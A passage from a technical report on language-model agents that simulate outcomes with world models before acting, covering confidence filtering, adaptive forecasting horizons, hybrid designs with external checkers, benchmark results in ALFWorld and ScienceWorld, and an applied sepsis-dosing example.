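The thresholds had to be as high as 0.999999 because the model was overconfident. In ALFWorld its average confidence was 0.99, while its forecasts scored only 0.76 out of 1 for overlap with the real text. Confidence was still a rough guide to accuracy, since the more confident of two forecasts was the more accurate one about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance.

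Gemma-4-26B-A4B did better with the system in all four settings, which combined two worlds with two styles of agent. It solved 164 of 448 tasks, compared with 145 without a world model. GPT-5.4-mini gained nothing overall, solving 245 tasks with the system and 246 without a world model. It improved slightly in two settings and got worse in the other two. In ALFWorld, success fell from 50.0% to 47.0% for the agent that reflects on its goal before acting, and in ScienceWorld it fell from 65.6% to 63.3% for the standard agent. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

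These totals count success in any of five attempts. On the first attempt, Gemma's standard agent did worse in ALFWorld with the filtered forecasts (19.4%) than without them (22.4%), but better in ScienceWorld (36.7% with them, 28.9% without).

The filter reduces the harm from wrong forecasts only when the world model assigns them low confidence, so it can't catch confident mistakes such as the forecast that the agent would pick up the soap bottle. The system also needs about two world-model operations per step and access to the probabilities behind each word, which some commercial models don't provide.

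In sepsis, a filter could hide forecasts with a large standard deviation, which would have removed some of the noise from the example of the 76-year-old man. It would not catch a drug effect that the network had learned wrongly from thousands of records, because those forecasts could have a small standard deviation. Hiding forecasts for treatments that doctors rarely gave might work better.

### Choosing how far to look ahead

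A filter can't help when accurate forecasts stop too early. The four-hour sepsis forecasts have this problem, but much longer forecasts would accumulate errors. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose how far ahead to forecast at each step.

In the simpler version, the agent reads the situation and picks K, the number of steps to simulate, from 0 to 5 in ALFWorld. The agent then proposes K actions, one at a time, and a trained world model predicts the result of each. The agent reviews this simulated sequence for progress and problems before choosing its real action. With K = 0, it acts without a forecast.

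The other version learns which K to choose. The researchers took actions from expert demonstrations and measured how likely the agent was to choose the expert's action a* after seeing k steps of forecast. The training label for each situation is the k that maximises

log p(a* | situation, k-step forecast) − λ·k

where λ is a charge for each extra step. The agent first learns to reproduce these labels and the expert's actions. It then practises on tasks, with a reward that subtracts 0.2 for every imagined step. If completing a task earns 1 point, five imagined steps over the whole task would use up the reward for success, so the agent has a strong reason to simulate sparingly.

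When Liu and colleagues fixed the horizon, success in ALFWorld was highest at three steps and then declined, as forecasts became less accurate. The adaptive version did better than any fixed horizon and used less computation. These are its results with Qwen3-8B, where the ScienceWorld figures combine two sets of test tasks:

| | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating experts, no simulator | 70.7 | 53.6 |
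| Adaptive horizon, before reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 46.0 |
| Adaptive horizon, after reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 59.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, the agent with the simulator did no better than one trained only to imitate experts, and in ScienceWorld it did worse. Liu and colleagues attribute its later gain to learning when to simulate. But the agent without a simulator received no reinforcement learning, so some or most of that gain may come from practice at the tasks. In the RWML experiments, a slightly older model reached 81.0% in ALFWorld when trained with rewards for completing tasks, without a simulator or forecasting practice.

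The version without agent training was compared more fairly, against an agent that used a similar amount of computation to generate and compare several actions. It solved 41.4% of ALFWorld tasks and the other agent solved 36.4%, a difference of seven tasks out of 140 that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues later adapted this version for their own tests, and it did worse than no forecasts in seven of eight settings. This is probably because they used an untrained world model, whereas Liu and colleagues had trained theirs on records from the same environments. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 without such training was a worse world model than the 8-billion-parameter models that had it.

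The trained agent typically takes 14 seconds to make a decision and spends more than half of that time imagining. One decision in twenty takes over 30 seconds. These delays would not be a problem in sepsis treatment, where decisions are four hours apart. It would be harder to get a simulator that accepts a sequence of doses and stays accurate over a day or more.

### Leaving the checks to another program

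A language model may also misread forecasts or test only the action it already rates highest. An ordinary program can do some of the work of choosing which actions to test and interpreting the results. In LLM-Modulo, an influential design that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model suggests plans, separate programs check them, and the model fixes any errors they find. SimPlan, from the same year, combined a language model with classical search. A reliable checker can guarantee that the final plan obeys the rules it checks, but someone has to write those rules, which is much easier for a logistics puzzle than for a patient's treatment.

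Newer hybrids replace some of the written rules with a learned model. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, describe one for tasks made up of connected parts, such as a workflow in which some jobs must finish before others can start:

1. A small neural network forecasts the result of every available action and estimates its value and its risk.
2. The program gives the language model a shortlist of the most valuable and the riskiest actions, with their forecasts.
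3. The language model picks an action and writes down which parts of the task it expects to change.
4. The program compares this with the network's forecast. If they disagree strongly, the language model has to reconsider.
5. The system looks for a safer alternative if the chosen action seems too risky, then acts and observes the real result.

The program measures agreement by dividing the number of changes that appear in both forecasts by the number that appear in at least one. If the language model predicts that jobs A, B and C will change and the network predicts that B, C and D will, the agreement is 2/4, or 0.5. A low figure shows that at least one forecast is wrong, though it doesn't show which.

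In this design, the network examines every action, so the language model can't overlook one by never simulating it. The comparison can also expose a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. The system completed 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for a language-model agent that replans and 76.6% for the best other hybrid.

In the large-scale tests behind those figures, Song and Cai used a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini instead of running a language model. The program imitates how often the model makes false forecasts and how often a correction works, so the figures show only what would happen if real models responded to corrections at the assumed rates. The studies of how models read results suggest that models often notice a problem but keep their original answer.

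The drawback is that the designers must describe the task as a fixed set of parts and actions, and collect enough real examples to train the network. Sepsis treatment already meets part of that requirement, with 42 variables and 25 possible treatments. The world model is also small enough to run thousands of times per decision, so a program could simulate each treatment 100 times and give the language model the averages. Based on the earlier rough estimate of the noise, the standard error of the difference in lactate between two doses would be about 0.05 mmol/L. By comparison, the forecasts for low and very high fluid in the published example differ by 1.0 mmol/L.

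A few lines of code outside the model could also block both kinds of unsafe dose without any training, because each is defined by a simple rule about blood pressure and dose. The rate of extreme overdoses and underdoses by o3 would fall to zero, but that rate would no longer measure the model's judgement, and the model might still choose a dose just inside the limits.

A program that compares all 25 treatments would still need protection against errors the network has learned, such as a rule that excludes treatments doctors rarely gave to similar patients. The language model or a doctor would then have to judge the remaining treatments.
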